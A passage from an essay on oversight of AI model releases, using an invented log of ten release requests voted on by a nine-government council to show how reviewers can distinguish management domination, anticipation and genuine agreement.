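- requests that management withdrew before a vote, and why
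- options that members asked for and management did not offer, with the number of members who wanted each one
- how each member voted, and so the margin
- the dates of circulation and of the vote, and any change to the planned date.

The language-model study mentioned earlier recorded all the options, and only for that reason could it show that setters passed over offers that would have succeeded. The list of unmet requests gives a reviewer a similar record, although governments sometimes ask for more than they expect to get.

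Given what IMF directors thought of their own secretariat, the log should be kept by someone who works for the council. Delegates will speak more freely if the log stays confidential for a while. The IMF releases most of its board minutes after three years, and a lab could set a similar delay for the public but give its reviewers immediate access. Some bargaining will move to private telephone calls whatever the charter requires, so reviewers should also interview delegates, preferably after they have left the post.

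### A record of ten requests

In this invented record, a request needs five votes to pass, a failed request means no release, and the council must vote between 30 and 60 days after receiving the complete file. For requests 1 to 6 and request 10, the members have the same ideal points as in the nine-member example. For requests 7 to 9, they all want roughly the same release.

| Request | First draft | Final request | Vote | Option members wanted but were not offered | Days to vote |
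|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 5–4 | 4 (six members) | 58 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 5–4 | 4 (six members) | 59 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6–3 | 4 (five members) | 31 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 8–1 | None | 36 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 | 8–1 | None | 40 |
| 6 | 8 | 5 | 7–2 | None | 34 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 9–0 | None | 30 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 9–0 | None | 32 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 9–0 | None | 30 |
| 10 | 9 | Withdrawn | None | 5 (seven members) | – |

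The council approved all nine requests that it voted on. A reviewer who had only the approval rate would learn nothing more.

Requests 1 to 3 look like domination. Management got exactly what it first drafted, and each time a majority of the council wanted a 4 but never had the chance to vote for it. In requests 4 to 6, management cut its drafts by four steps on average and then won easily, which fits anticipation. In requests 7 to 9, nobody asked for anything different and everyone voted yes, so the natural reading is agreement.

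Readers need several columns to tell these requests apart. The draft stayed the same in requests 3 and 7, but five members were unhappy with request 3 and none with request 7. Requests 4 and 7 both passed comfortably, but request 4 did so only after a large cut. If a lab could log only one more thing, the options that members wanted and didn't get would probably be the most useful.

The most cautious member voted no in six of the nine votes, so its roll rate is 67%. The next three have rates of 44%, 33% and 22%. The member at 4 has a rate of 0%, although it asked for a narrower release three times and never got one.

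Both five-to-four wins came in the last two days before the deadline, and every other vote took place by day 40. Management may have waited until it had secured the fifth vote, as Jarden's managers seem to have done. Or a divided council may have needed longer to decide. The reviewer would want to know who chose the dates and whether the fifth government got anything for its support.

Request 10 doesn't appear in the voting figures. As drafted, it would have won only four votes, so the council did stop a release at 9. But management also declined to propose a release at 5, which would have passed by seven votes to two. If management proposes a 5 a month later, it has conceded, but if the model stays unreleased until a friendlier government takes office, management was holding out for more.

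Management can game a log like this one. A director who knows that reviewers count concessions can easily look flexible by opening with a 9 that nobody wanted and retreating to an 8. Reviewers can use the lab's test records to check for this too. If the staff never tested the model for open access, the lab was probably not serious about offering it.

It also matters who asked for the cuts in requests 4 to 6. If they all came from the country that pays for half the lab, then that one government constrains management, but the council as a whole may not.

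The hardest case is a management that softens its plans before writing anything down. It might have wanted an 8 for request 7 but started with a 5 because it knew an 8 would cause trouble. The log would look the same if management had agreed with the voters. The best evidence comes from changes that management didn't cause, such as an election that replaces the pivotal government with a more cautious one. If the pivotal member moves from 4 to 3, the standard forecast falls from 8 to 6, and a management that has been requesting as much as it could get approved should cut its requests by about that much. If its requests stay the same and still pass easily, it was probably asking for what it wanted all along. A reviewer should check for other events at the same time, since a serious security incident could make both the voters and management more cautious.
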